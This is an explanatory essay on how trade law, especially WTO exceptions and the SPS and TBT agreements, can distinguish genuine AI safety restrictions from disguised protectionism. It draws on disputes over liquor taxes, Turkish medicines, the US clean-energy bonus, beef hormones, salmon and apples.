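# Telling genuine AI safety restrictions apart from disguised protectionism

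## How safety rules can protect domestic firms, and what trade law does about it

Protectionism means restricting foreign suppliers to benefit domestic ones. It is disguised when a government presents the restriction as serving some other aim, most often health, safety or security. Exporters of beef and cigarettes have accused governments of this for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and their home governments now make the same accusation when another country bars their models or imposes heavy safety requirements on them. Limits on Chinese models are an obvious candidate for such a complaint.

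An accusation of disguised protectionism is hard to prove or refute, because a single rule can reduce a real risk and also remove a foreign competitor. Outsiders can read the rule, examine the evidence behind it and see who loses sales, but they cannot observe why officials wanted it. In 1985 European governments decided to exclude beef from cattle raised on growth hormones. American officials called this protection for European farmers, while European officials called it a sensible health measure. Sykes (1999) recounts in *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* that the dispute continued after a 1998 ruling against Europe.

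That ruling came from the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has administered the main agreements on world trade since 1995 and hears disputes between its member governments. Its most detailed tests for suspect safety rules are in the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement does not cover AI, because its definitions are limited to pests, diseases, and additives, contaminants or toxins in food. Governments may apply its tests to AI by analogy, but they don't have to. The TBT Agreement, on technical rules for products, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) may bind AI measures directly. How far they do so depends on whether a model is a product or a service, which is unsettled.

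### How a safety rule shelters domestic firms

The most direct way to protect domestic firms is a ban, which need not mention foreign ones. European farmers reportedly used no growth hormones, so the ban on hormone-treated beef cost them nothing. When Europe later admitted beef certified as hormone-free, American growers had to track which animals had received hormones, keep the carcasses separate at the packing house and document all of it. Trade lawyers call this de facto discrimination, meaning that a rule puts foreign suppliers at a disadvantage without mentioning origin.

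Testing requirements can have a similar effect but are less visible. In one of Sykes's examples, regulators might demand more clinical trials from foreign drug makers than from local ones. Even a test that costs every firm the same is a greater burden on a foreign firm with few sales in the country, because it spreads the cost over fewer units. Design rules are subtler. A transport ministry could require a type of airbag that only domestic factories make, although other types are cheaper and protect passengers equally well.

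Delay can also protect domestic firms. A laboratory that does mandatory testing may quietly process domestic goods first, and perishable imports lose value while they wait. An AI model that its developer expects to replace within months would also lose much of its value in a long queue. Finally, a government may exempt local producers outright, for example by banning a preservative in imported food but allowing it in domestic food.

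Safety rules can protect domestic firms even when no one intends them to. A regulator may not know that manufacturers abroad reach the same level of safety by another method, and foreign firms, which have to translate the rules and hire local lawyers, tend to learn of changes late. Sykes therefore uses a broader term than disguised protectionism, "regulatory protectionism", which does not depend on intent. He defines it as any cost disadvantage that a regulation imposes on foreign firms either by discriminating against them or in a way unnecessary to some genuine, non-protectionist objective.

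Sykes also shows why this form of protection wastes more than a tariff does. He imagines a government that makes foreign suppliers hire someone to sit on a flagpole and cluck like a chicken for an hour for every unit they sell. If they sell 1,000 units and the wage is $10 an hour, they spend $10,000 on labor that produces nothing. A tariff of $10 per unit would raise import prices by the same amount and protect domestic firms equally well, but the $10,000 would go to the treasury. If the workers could have earned only $6 an hour elsewhere, the clucking rule gives them a gain of $4,000 and wastes the other $6,000. Both policies also cause the ordinary losses of any trade barrier, since some buyers go without and less efficient domestic firms expand. The extra waste disappears only if the labor has no other use, or if the requirement is so burdensome that no supplier tries to meet it and the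 rule becomes an import ban in effect.

The comparison holds only for requirements that achieve nothing. A $10,000 test that catches dangerous products has some benefit, and the disagreement is usually about how much.

### Why lower tariffs made such rules more attractive

Tariffs may be a cheaper way to protect an industry than safety rules, but trade agreements gave governments a reason to use safety rules instead by limiting tariffs. Average tariffs on industrial goods fell from about 40 percent in 1947 to about 4 percent after the Uruguay Round, the negotiation that created the WTO, according to *Technical Barriers to Trade TBT and Sanitary and Phytosanitary measures SPS*, a set of slides from CAREC, a Central Asian cooperation program. Governments also accepted "bound" rates, which are tariff ceilings they may not exceed without renegotiating.

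In a 1998 introduction to the SPS Agreement, WTO staff predicted that pressure to misuse health rules would grow as other trade barriers fell (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). They called a health restriction with no health justification a "particularly deceptive and difficult barrier to challenge" because of its technical complexity.

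Statistical evidence partly supports this. Kuenzel (2020), in *Non-tariff Measures*, matched tariffs to the new food-safety and technical rules that 65 WTO members reported between 1996 and 2018, across about 1,200 product categories. Tariff cuts by themselves had little effect on the number of new rules. The gap between the tariff a country charged and its bound ceiling mattered more. Products with no gap were about twice as likely to face a new measure the following year as products with a gap of 10 percent or more. The United States, China and the European Union are among the six members with the least room to raise tariffs, which are already at or above the ceiling for over 80 percent of their product categories.

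This is consistent with governments turning to regulation when they can no longer raise tariffs, but the literature is mixed. Some of the studies that Kuenzel reviews find that rules replace tariffs, while others find that the two move together, as in Colombia's reforms of 1985 to 1994, when both fell. Kuenzel's data also include every rule that governments reported, whether justified or a sham. A pattern across thousands of products can justify general suspicion, but it cannot identify which particular rules are suspect.

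### The duties, the exceptions and the 1995 agreements

Negotiators knew about this problem before any world trade body existed. The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions* records that during talks in London in 1946, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg warned that clauses protecting animal or plant health were often "misused for indirect protection". The drafters addressed this concern in the GATT, the basic agreement on trade in goods.

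The *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (GATT 1947) requires two kinds of equal treatment. National treatment means a government may not treat an imported product worse than a similar domestic one, so it cannot ban a preservative only in imports. Most-favored-nation treatment means it may not treat one member's product worse than a similar product from any other country, so it cannot admit one country's toys without inspection while holding another's identical toys to inspect them. Another article prohibits import bans and quotas, with some exceptions.

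A government that breaches one of these duties can defend itself under the general exceptions in Article XX, which excuse measures taken for listed aims such as public morals, health or the conservation of natural resources. A ban on importing a toxic paint might qualify. The government must show that its measure fits a listed aim and, if that aim is health or morals, that the measure is "necessary". It must then satisfy the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, which forbids applying the measure so as to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on international trade. The chapeau descends directly from the 1946 warning. Because it concerns how a government applies a rule, a sound rule can fail if officials enforce it selectively.

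One weakness of Article XX as a safeguard is that it applies only when a rule breaches some other duty. A pointless rule that treated everyone alike could escape it. The 1995 agreements closed much of that gap by requiring countries to justify their rules even when the rules breach no other duty.

Under the SPS Agreement, a limit on pesticide residues in fruit must be based on scientific principles and a risk assessment, even if it applies equally to domestic and imported fruit. If the evidence is insufficient, a government may set a provisional limit, but it must seek better evidence and review the limit within a reasonable time.

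The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies to all products, so it would cover a rule on how long a fire door must withstand flames. Such a rule must not restrict trade more than necessary to fulfill a legitimate objective, and the agreement lists national security, human safety and the prevention of deception as examples. Several of its clauses correspond closely to the devices described above. Wherever appropriate, governments must specify how a product should perform rather than how its maker should design it. Testing bodies must not give foreign products a less favorable place in the queue than domestic ones, and they must charge equitable fees and avoid placing their laboratories where applicants cannot conveniently reach them. If a manufacturer modifies an approved product, the new test may cover only what is needed to restore confidence in it. If the agreement applies to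 AI developers, this last clause would matter a good deal to them because they update their models constantly.

GATS applies similar rules to services, with less force. The duty not to favor one foreign country over another applies generally, apart from exemptions that members listed when they joined, as The Commonwealth explains. National treatment applies only to the services that a member has listed, subject to any conditions in that list. For example, a country that has listed data processing without conditions could not let domestic firms sell it online while forbidding foreign firms to do so, unless a GATS exception applied. The exceptions, in Article XIV, begin with a chapeau much like the one in the GATT.

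A government that believes another has broken these rules first requests consultations, which are allotted 60 days in the WTO's guide to disputes. If talks fail, the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, sets up a panel of three or sometimes five experts, who have about six months to report to the parties. Within 60 days of the report's circulation to members, either the Body adopts it or a party appeals, according to the Cato Institute (2019). Members can reject a report only by consensus, which would have to include the winner. Appeals on points of law go to the Appellate Body, which should rule within 90 days but has had no members since 2020. A losing government gets a reasonable period to change its measure. If it doesn't, the Dispute Settlement Body can authorize the winner to retaliate. The whole procedure is meant to take about a year, or fifteen months with an appeal.

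### A free choice of goal, a justified choice of means

Under all these provisions, each government may decide how much safety it wants, which WTO law calls its appropriate level of protection, but it must justify the means it uses to pursue that level. If a country will tolerate no more than one death in a million from some product, its trading partners cannot insist that it accept ten. But they can point out that inspection would meet the target as well as the country's import ban does, and ask why it chose the ban.

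Strictness alone therefore does not violate trade law. Suppose a country sets unusually tight limits on car emissions, and foreign manufacturers pay more per car to comply because they sell few cars there. If the limits apply to everyone and no less restrictive rule would produce equally clean air, Sykes does not count them as regulatory protectionism, however much trade they block. Writing in 1999, he held that WTO law does not weigh the harm to trade against the value of the goal. Later tribunals did bring some weighing into the word "necessary", but they left governments free to choose how much protection from harm to seek. Staiger and Sykes (2009), in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation*, nevertheless observe that WTO disputes center on regulation that is allegedly too stringent, not too lax.

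Under this bargain, evidence that an AI rule is protectionist would have to come from how that rule works, not from the common argument that Europe regulates more than the United States. The two were taking different approaches in September 2026, when American officials urged the G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators while the European Commission was sending its first requests for information under its AI Act to more than 30 providers (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

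A government could exploit its freedom to choose safety levels by announcing an extreme level only where imports dominate the market. The SPS Agreement partly addresses this by requiring members to avoid arbitrary differences in the levels they choose for different situations, where those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. The TBT Agreement, which is more likely to apply to AI, has no equivalent clause.

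### Four kinds of safety rule

Suppose a government requires every AI model to pass a security test at one national laboratory before anyone may sell access to it. There are at least four possible explanations for such a rule.

The rule may be genuine. In that case, officials have identified a real risk, the test detects it, only this laboratory can run the test competently, and foreign developers get the same treatment as domestic ones. Some foreign firms may still give up on the market, but trade law permits a genuine safety rule to have that effect.

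Or the rule may be sincere but badly designed. Officials worry about the same risk, but they chose a laboratory with a nine-month queue and never asked whether foreign laboratories could run the test. Domestic developers benefit even though nobody meant to protect them, and the rule falls within Sykes's definition because it burdens foreigners more than safety requires. Showing officials a less burdensome way to get the same result ought to be enough to change their minds.

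A rule that uses safety as a pretext can be worded identically to a genuine one. The ministry behind it wants local developers to win customers, and the required test measures nothing that matters for safety. Better evidence will not persuade such a government to change the rule, because evidence was never the reason for it. The government will respond to a complaint by finding another justification.

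Mixed motives are probably the most common case and certainly the most awkward. Security officials may want a safety test because they fear the risk, while domestic developers lobby for it because it hurts their rivals, and the legislature passes it with votes from both camps. The Cato Institute's *Regulatory Protectionism* describes social activists and commercial interests who "join forces" behind rules that restrict imports. Cato campaigns for free trade and sees mostly harm in these alliances, but they can also produce rules that people need. A lobbyist's leaked email would prove that protectionism played a part, but the risk might still be real. When there are two motives, looking for the true one is less useful than asking whether the public would be any less safe without the features that hurt foreign suppliers, such as a single testing laboratory or a long queue.

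## Testing whether safety is the real purpose

Nobody can observe officials' motives, so WTO panels infer a measure's purpose from evidence that outsiders can check: its text, the record of its adoption, its design and structure, and its expected operation.

### From liquor taxes to medicines

The method comes from disputes over liquor taxes. Japan taxed whisky, brandy and vodka more heavily than shochu, a traditional Japanese spirit. Under the GATT, a government may not tax competing products differently "so as to afford protection" to domestic production. In 1996 the WTO's Appellate Body acknowledged that a tax's aim can be hard to determine, but held that its protective application usually shows in "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure". A large enough gap between tax rates might be enough evidence by itself. Japan also had high import duties that kept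 foreign shochu out, while its liquor tax put other foreign spirits at a disadvantage. Together, the duties and the tax isolated Japanese shochu from competition.

Chile's tax, which reached the Appellate Body in 1999, was subtler because it depended only on alcoholic strength. Chile taxed spirits of up to 35 percent alcohol at 27 percent. The rate then rose by four percentage points for each extra degree, up to 47 percent for anything above 39. Roughly three-quarters of Chilean production fell in the lowest bracket, and about 95 percent of competing imports fell in the highest. Chile said that it wanted, among other things, to raise revenue and discourage drinking, but neither purpose explains why the rate should rise by 20 points over about four degrees of alcohol. The Appellate Body thought it had to compare the tax's visible features with its stated purposes, and it ruled against Chile.

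The Appellate Body also rejected the panel's use of Chile's earlier, openly discriminatory taxes as evidence against the new one, because assuming that a government has continued its old protectionism comes close to presuming bad faith. *Determining a Measure's Purpose* (2016), a post on a trade law blog, uses the Chilean case to discuss how one might evaluate a measure's legitimacy, and leaves open whether doing so means looking for protectionist intent. It doesn't have to, because a tribunal can find that a tax protects domestic distillers without finding that anyone lied about its purpose.

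In the liquor cases, the complaining governments had to prove protection. But when a government invokes the general exceptions, it must itself show that it took the measure for the aim it names. This first step, which trade lawyers call the design test, used to be easy to pass. Colombia, for example, defended a tariff on clothing and footwear as a way to fight money laundering. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) recounts that the panel found that the decree never mentioned money laundering and that Colombia's supporting statements all dated from after the dispute began. On appeal, however, the Appellate Body held that a measure passes the design test if it is "not incapable" of serving the aim, though Colombia lost at the next step, the necessity test.

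A dispute over medicines made the first step harder. Turkey's social security agency reimburses pharmacies for part of the price of medicines. The government required foreign drug makers to commit to producing certain medicines in Turkey, and the agency stopped paying for the products of companies that did not. When the European Union complained, Turkey replied that dependence on imports endangered patients. It argued that foreign producers might sell elsewhere because Turkish prices were low, and that a fall in the lira could make imported medicines unaffordable.

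The panel rejected this defense, and three arbitrators, standing in for the missing Appellate Body, upheld the result in the WTO's *Turkey* (2022) award. The panel found the risk hypothetical. Turkey could not name one product that had run short for either reason, and any government could make the same argument about any essential import. Official documents from the time linked the requirement to industrial policy, not to any specific health concern. The government aimed to raise domestic producers' share of demand from 40 to 60 percent, and the panel saw no rational relationship between that target and an uninterrupted supply of safe, affordable medicines. It accepted that building up an industry could have a health purpose if a government demonstrated such a relationship.

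According to Weihuan Zhou's (2023) commentary on the *Turkey* award, no earlier tribunal had rejected a health defense at the design test alone. Less than four years later, a panel rejected an American defense in the same way.

### The American clean-energy bonus

The US Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 gives tax credits to renewable energy projects. One credit covers 6 percent of a project's investment cost, or 30 percent if the developer meets conditions on wages and apprenticeships. The dispute concerned a 10-percentage-point bonus for domestic content. A $100 million solar farm that met the wage and apprenticeship conditions could claim $30 million if it used imported materials and $40 million if it used enough American ones. To earn the bonus, a developer had to buy all its structural steel and iron from American producers, along with a minimum share of manufactured components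 such as solar panels. That share began at 40 percent and was due to reach 55 percent in 2027.

China filed WTO complaint DS623 in March 2024. The United States did not contest that the bonus broke the rules on national treatment and subsidies. Its entire defense was the exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals". The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which argues American cases at the WTO, set out that defense in its *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2025). It argued that public morals are a nation's standards of right and wrong, and that American standards appear in the Sherman Act of 1890 against monopolies, the constitutional ban on slavery, and the criminal statutes on theft of trade secrets. The USTR said China had violated these standards on its way to controlling almost 95 percent of the early stages of solar manufacturing.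 It argued that the bonus would help build factories elsewhere, so that American buyers would no longer reward such conduct.

The panel first had to decide how closely to examine this argument. Under the lenient standard from Colombia's appeal, the bonus needed only to be "not incapable" of protecting morals. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) explains that the panel instead made what it called an "objective and independent assessment" of the whole record. On this view, a measure can serve a moral aim without having been taken for that aim.

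The panel then asked which of the American values counted as public morals. It accepted the norms against theft and forced labor, as did China. It did not accept the norm against unfair competition. According to Jingyuan Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, American competition statutes prohibit a much narrower range of conduct than the United States was complaining about in China, and the United States had not explained what wider moral principle covered the rest. China had also submitted executive orders in which American presidents pursued "dominance" in energy and AI, along with a law to restore American leadership in semiconductors. The panel thought this evidence cast doubt on whether the United States had a "broad and unitary public moral" against non-market conduct. It also did not accept the norm against coercion, because the United States never defined what it covered.

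Theft and forced labor could still support a defense if the United States had designed the bonus to combat them. The Act and its regulations did not mention morals. The panel did not treat that omission as decisive, and it also considered what officials had said. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and several senators had promoted the law as a way to improve energy security, supply chains and domestic manufacturing. The United States cited a fact sheet in its favor because it mentioned China's unfair trade, but the fact sheet described the bonus first as a way "to strengthen American solar manufacturing".

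The design of the bonus did more damage to the American case. A developer who used Chinese steel lost the bonus but kept the base credit, $30 million of public money in the example above. The panel concluded that the steel requirement "does not, and cannot, express any kind of moral disapprobation". Steel from Japan, Canada and the European Union was also ineligible for the bonus, although the United States regarded those governments as like-minded on theft and forced labor. When the panel pressed the point, the United States confirmed that it had not designed the bonus to encourage production in allied countries. Even the strictest threshold for components would have let a developer buy 45 percent of them from China, and the panel found no rational connection between a sliding percentage and a moral principle.

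The finding about Canadian steel is more persuasive than the one about Chinese steel. Congress might have left the base credit open to projects with Chinese steel because it wanted to discourage one supplier but also wanted solar farms built quickly. That compromise does not explain the treatment of Canadian steel, which was a good alternative if the objection was to forced labor in Xinjiang.

The panel stopped its analysis after finding that the United States did not design the bonus to protect morals. It did not consider whether the bonus was necessary. It also did not reach the chapeau, so it never ruled on whether the bonus was a disguised restriction on trade. The United States appealed the following month, but the Appellate Body had no members to hear the appeal.

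USTR (2026) responded on the day of the panel's report that it was "absurd" to question American concern for fair competition. The title of its statement refers to "U.S. Actions to Reindustrialize Our Economy", which is close to the purpose the panel inferred. But the statement is weak evidence of what Congress wanted in 2022, because it is the Trump administration's description of a law passed under Biden.

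The choice of defense also limits what one can conclude from the ruling, because a panel tests only the purpose that a government puts forward. The bonus may have had another legitimate aim that nobody argued. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, whom Naidu quotes, thinks the exceptions for health or for conserving natural resources would have been more plausible defenses, and that the administration preferred losing to defending Biden's climate policy.

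### Four questions for an AI rule

A panel would apply this reasoning to an AI measure only if a government defended the measure under the general exceptions. Legislators, journalists and foreign ministries can borrow it at any time, as four questions:

- What did officials say about the rule when they adopted it?
- Does its scope follow the danger they described?
- Does it shut out suppliers from allied countries that pose no such danger?
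- Does the government do at home what it condemns abroad?

Suppose a country bars its public hospitals from using AI models developed abroad, and the health minister explains that a hostile government could obtain patients' records.

If the record included a security agency's memo, written months before the ban, on who could read the data that hospitals send to foreign servers, it would support the minister. Announcing the ban while opening a domestic AI laboratory and promising it the hospitals' business would count against her. Explanations that first appear after a trading partner complains deserve little weight, as Colombia's panel thought. A ban is not suspect merely because its own text gives no reasons.

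As for scope, patients' records are exposed to whoever controls the servers that process them. A foreign model running on a hospital's own computers, with no outside connection, keeps the records inside the hospital, while a domestic model running on rented servers in the hostile country sends them to the place the minister fears. If the ban covers the first and allows the second, it is based on the developer's nationality rather than the danger. An earlier panel noticed a similar mismatch when the United States used the morals defense for its tariffs on Chinese goods. The law firm Allen & Overy's *WTO Panel Issues Ruling on U.S. Tariffs Against China* (2020) says the first list of products seemed to reflect the value of the imports and the risk of disrupting the American economy. The United States had not shown how it connected particular products to the Chinese practices it considered immoral.

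The minister might answer that a foreign developer could hide malicious behavior in the model itself, which would be dangerous even without a connection. That could well be true, but it is a different danger, and it would help to know whether anyone in her ministry had raised it before the ban.

Scope also includes how far a rule goes. A 10 percent subsidy for hospitals that choose domestic models would resemble the American bonus, and it would be an odd response to espionage because hospitals could still buy foreign models. The analogy is limited, though, because many risks vary by degree, while moral objections to forced labor rarely do. A government that fears dependence on one foreign supplier might sensibly cap that supplier's share of hospital contracts at 45 percent and lower the cap as alternatives appear. A sliding threshold could therefore help a government in a case about safety,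 even though it hurt the United States in a case about morals.

The ban on all foreign models also shuts out developers in friendly countries. If the minister fears a hostile government, she has to explain why a hospital may not use a French or Canadian model. She could argue instead that any foreign supplier might cut the hospitals off in a crisis. That would explain why the ban includes allies, but it is close to Turkey's argument about medicines, and she would need evidence that such a cutoff was more than a theoretical possibility.

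Checking whether a government applies the same restrictions to domestic companies helps with some dangers but is nearly useless for others. If a model can help an amateur produce a pathogen, it matters little who developed it, so a government that restricts such models only when they are foreign needs to justify the difference. Espionage is different, because a government has less reason to worry about its own intelligence service reading hospital records than about a rival's. More lenient treatment of domestic suppliers is therefore weak evidence that a rule against foreign spying is protectionist. It would be stronger evidence if domestic companies were free to sell the same records to brokers who resell them abroad.

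Jingyuan Zhou concludes from the American case that a government invoking public morals must not adopt measures similar to those it calls immoral. If the United States defended a restriction on Chinese AI models by objecting to state support for China's AI industry, the order on AI dominance that China cited in the solar case would be even more damaging.

### Mixed motives and better preambles

Few real AI rules would allow clear answers to all four questions. A government that worries about AI usually also wants an AI industry of its own, and the same minister may be responsible for both safety and industry.

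Weihuan Zhou thinks the Turkish decision handled this badly. Governments often have both protectionist and other reasons for adopting localization requirements. Zhou accepts that Turkey mainly wanted to develop its drug industry, but argues that the requirement had at least some bearing on health. Turkey had submitted evidence of shortages of certain medicines, plans for healthcare reform that included local supply, and the effects of pandemic restrictions on the global medicine trade. Zhou finds the pandemic restrictions hard to reconcile with the panel's view that the risk was hypothetical. The requirement would have increased domestic drug makers' profits, but it might also have helped Turkish patients in the next pandemic.

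Zhou would have ruled that Turkey passed the design test. The panel could then have asked whether any of the European Union's suggested alternatives would protect patients equally well and, if none did, whether the discrimination against imports was justifiable. Zhou also doubts that a separate design test is needed, since the text of the health exception uses only the word "necessary".

For AI rules this is a serious objection. A panel that stops once it has identified an industrial purpose never learns how much safety the rule provides. The arbitrators in Turkey's case repeated an earlier warning that panels should not end the analysis too early and miss crucial parts of the defense, though they thought this panel had not done so. But almost any restriction could meet the old standard of being "not incapable" of improving safety in some way, and Turkey's argument, if accepted, would have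 justified making nearly every essential product at home. The design test seems most useful for rejecting rules that have no sensible connection to the stated danger. When the connection is real but protectionists also helped to write the rule, the necessity test is better suited.

Governments can also learn from the cases they lose. Naidu concludes that anyone who now wants to defend industrial policy on moral grounds will probably need a legislative record "that speaks in genuinely moral terms". A ministry can create one by commissioning a report on AI risks, putting the word "safety" in the preamble and telling the minister not to mention jobs. This makes official statements a poor test in the long run. The test is also unfair, because it penalizes ministers who openly say that a rule will help local companies as well as make AI safer, and misses more careful ministers with worse motives.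 Governments can instead claim national security, an exception under which, as Galbraith and Wu point out, panels defer more to them.

A rule's design is harder to fake than the words used to defend it, because changing the design means giving up something policymakers may want. To make the bonus look like a moral measure, Congress could have opened it to Canadian and Japanese steel, but American steelmakers would then have lost much of their advantage. It could have denied the base credit to projects with Chinese steel, but some of those solar farms might never have been built. Likewise, once the minister exempts allied developers and foreign models that run on the hospitals' own computers from the hospital ban, the domestic laboratory faces most of its competitors again. Even if her motives were protectionist, the rule now does little for the laboratory, so her motives matter less.

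A rule that doesn't fit the danger well may also be a sincere mistake, but a ministry that cares about patients' records can correct it without weakening their protection much. When asked about its allies, the United States answered that the bonus was about American content.

The hardest cases for this method are rules like Chile's, where a neutral criterion happens to divide domestic products from foreign ones. A regulator could require expensive safety tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and set the threshold just above the largest domestic model. The rule would not mention nationality and would treat allies and rivals alike, and the minister could have cited only safety in public. The approach used in the Chilean case would be to see which models fall on each side of the threshold, then ask whether the danger rises there. Anyone can compare a spirit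 of 35 percent alcohol with one of 39, but the relationship between training computation and danger is much less certain, so a regulator could offer a plausible reason for almost any threshold. Deciding whether this one is suspicious requires evidence about the models.

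## Requiring scientific evidence of the risk

The SPS Agreement requires scientific evidence, which gives panels another way to judge a suspect rule. In *Japan*, a commentary on a dispute about apples, Neven and Weiler (2006) emphasize that the agreement constrains measures even when they are neither discriminatory nor protectionist. A panel can therefore ask whether the science supports a rule without judging the motive behind it.

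The TBT Agreement only lists scientific and technical information among the things relevant to assessing a risk. So although the SPS Agreement does not cover AI, its disputes are the most detailed guide to when evidence supports a restriction. A regulator who sets a computation threshold for safety tests, or bars a foreign model outright, faces the same problem of showing that the evidence supports the measure.

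### What the SPS Agreement requires

The general duty is in Article 2.2 of the WTO agreement, which bars governments from maintaining a health measure "without sufficient scientific evidence". The duty covers maintaining a measure as well as adopting one, so a ban that the evidence once justified can become unlawful as knowledge improves.

Article 5.1 requires governments to base their measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Article 5.2 lists the factors they must take into account. The first is the available scientific evidence, and others include production, inspection and testing methods.

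An annex defines two kinds of risk assessment. For pests and diseases, a government must evaluate the likelihood that they will enter, establish themselves or spread, along with the biological and economic consequences. If it is worried about a beetle in imported timber, for example, it would have to estimate how likely the beetle is to arrive and survive, and what it would do to the forests. For additives, contaminants and toxins in food, the government must evaluate the "potential for adverse effects" on health, so it would have to show that a dye in candy can harm people who eat it. The difference between "likelihood" and "potential" matters for AI.

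### Evidence about the right danger

Europe lost the beef hormones case in 1998 although it had submitted reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and articles by individual scientists showing that the hormones can cause cancer. The WTO's Appellate Body agreed that this evidence showed a general risk of cancer, but the studies had not examined the residues that remain in meat when farmers use the hormones to make cattle grow. The studies that did examine these residues had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

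Dr. Lucier, one of the scientific experts advising the panel, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat with added estrogen. In a footnote, the Appellate Body calculated that up to 371 people in the European Union might get cancer on this estimate. (It applied the rate to the whole population of 371 million, including men, so about half that figure would be closer to what Lucier said.) The Appellate Body still gave the estimate little weight, because Lucier had not derived it from research on residues in meat with added estrogen.

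Europe also argued that farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would not catch them. The panel had refused to consider this because it regarded enforcement problems as a matter of policy, not science. The Appellate Body called the refusal a fundamental legal error. It said a risk assessment concerns danger "in the real world where people live and work and die", which includes danger from misuse. But Europe had not assessed how often farmers misused the hormones. The best evidence it could offer was a conference paper with a theoretical framework for studying the problem.

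The ruling on one synthetic hormone, melengestrol acetate, is the most awkward for anyone applying these tests to AI. There was almost no evidence about the hormone, and the United States and Canada declined to submit the assessments they knew of because the material was confidential and proprietary. Europe argued that the hormone mimics progesterone, which scientists had studied, but nothing in the record showed how similar the two were or what the residues would do to people, and Europe lost on this hormone too. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their own models, so a test that counted their silence in their favor would reward them for keeping that evidence secret.

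Japan made a mistake similar to Europe's when it tried to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Its risk assessment considered all the plants that might carry the disease together. Nursery stock is a known carrier, but nobody had shown that apples spread the disease, so a combined estimate was of little use for judging apples. In 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may study many routes at once but must assign a likelihood to each. It remarked that "risk of cancer" means little unless a cause is specified, such as smoking cigarettes.

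The timing of a study matters less here than it does when a tribunal looks for a measure's purpose. The hormones panel wanted proof that European officials had taken the studies into account, and noted that the preambles to their laws cited none. The Appellate Body rejected this approach. A measure is "based on" a risk assessment if the two have a rational relationship, meaning that the results reasonably support the measure, and a government may use an assessment by another country or an international organization. In the apples case, however, the Appellate Body warned against assessments carried out to justify a decision already made. Two of the experts thought Japan's assessment had prejudged its outcome, since it considered only the measures already in force and concluded that Japan needed all of them. A government can still support a rule with a later study, but the study should be designed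 so that it could have found the rule unjustified.

### From possible to probable

Australia banned fresh, chilled and frozen Pacific salmon to protect its own fish from 24 diseases. According to one expert, a 1995 draft government report evaluated the data and concluded that the risk was negligible. The final report, a year later, gave more weight to unknowns and in places offered only vague statements that something bad might happen.

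The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that this was not a proper risk assessment. To assess the risk from pests or diseases, a government must identify which ones it wants to keep out and the harm they would do, evaluate how likely they are to enter and spread, and evaluate how each possible measure would change that likelihood. The second requirement takes more than showing that an outbreak is possible, but the government may express the likelihood in words instead of numbers, and no minimum applies. Australia also failed the third requirement because it listed ways to reduce the risk without seriously comparing how well they worked.

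Australia could not excuse these gaps by pointing to unknowns. Scientists can never prove that a product will not hurt anyone, and if that doubt were enough, governments could ban almost any import. The Appellate Body held that the risk must be ascertainable, but it did not deny that a government may aim to reduce that risk to zero.

The Appellate Body then called the absence of a proper risk assessment a "strong indication" that a measure is a disguised trade restriction rather than a real health measure. It also relied on other signs, including Australia's more lenient treatment of other fish. The inference is reasonable for salmon, because veterinary authorities have long experience of assessing animal diseases. It is weaker for AI, because methods of assessing the risks are new and disputed, and a poor assessment may be the best that a worried ministry could produce.

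A WTO panel rejected Japan's rules on apples from the United States because they were too strict for the risk. Japan excluded apples from an orchard if fire blight was found within a 500-meter buffer zone around it, and required orchards to be inspected at least three times a year. The panel broke the risk into steps: an infected apple would have to leave the United States, the bacteria would have to survive storage and shipping, and they would then have to pass from the apple to a living plant in Japan. The panel found that mature apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected, and nobody had demonstrated the last step experimentally. It concluded that the risk was negligible and the rules were "clearly disproportionate" to it, which meant that Japan was maintaining them without sufficient evidence.

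Japan objected that careless or dishonest exporters might ship infected fruit. The panel accepted that a government may consider such failures, but the experts described the risk as small or debatable. Japan's only evidence about American export controls was a shipment of apples to Taiwan that contained moth larvae.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile completely with a government's freedom to choose its level of protection. A country that wants no fire blight at all might sensibly impose heavy rules against a tiny risk. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* largely defends the Appellate Body but, for this reason, questions its standards for sufficient evidence and adequate risk assessments. The Appellate Body cautioned that comparing the size of the risk with the weight of the measure is only one way to judge whether evidence is sufficient.

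### When scientists disagree

A government does not have to follow the scientific majority. In the hormones case, the Appellate Body accepted that responsible governments may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and seems imminent. Lucier was a qualified scientist with a divergent opinion, but he had no research on the risk in question.

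Someone must then decide whether a dissenting view is respectable, and trade panels are badly placed to do it. Their members are not toxicologists, although they can appoint scientific advisers. In 1998 the Appellate Body told panels not to redo the government's analysis, but also not to show it "total deference". Japan later argued that the panel in the apples case should have deferred more and viewed the evidence from Japan's own, more cautious perspective. The Appellate Body rejected this argument because a panel bound to the importing country's reading of the evidence could not assess the facts objectively.

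The sequel to the hormones case gave regulating governments somewhat more leeway. After losing the first case, Europe gathered 17 new studies and three opinions from its scientific committee, and in 2003 it permanently banned one hormone, estradiol. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory tariffs, and Europe challenged them. Prévost, in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement* (2024), recounts that the Appellate Body warned panels not to substitute their own scientific judgment for the risk assessor's. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's findings against Europe but could not settle whether the new ban was lawful.

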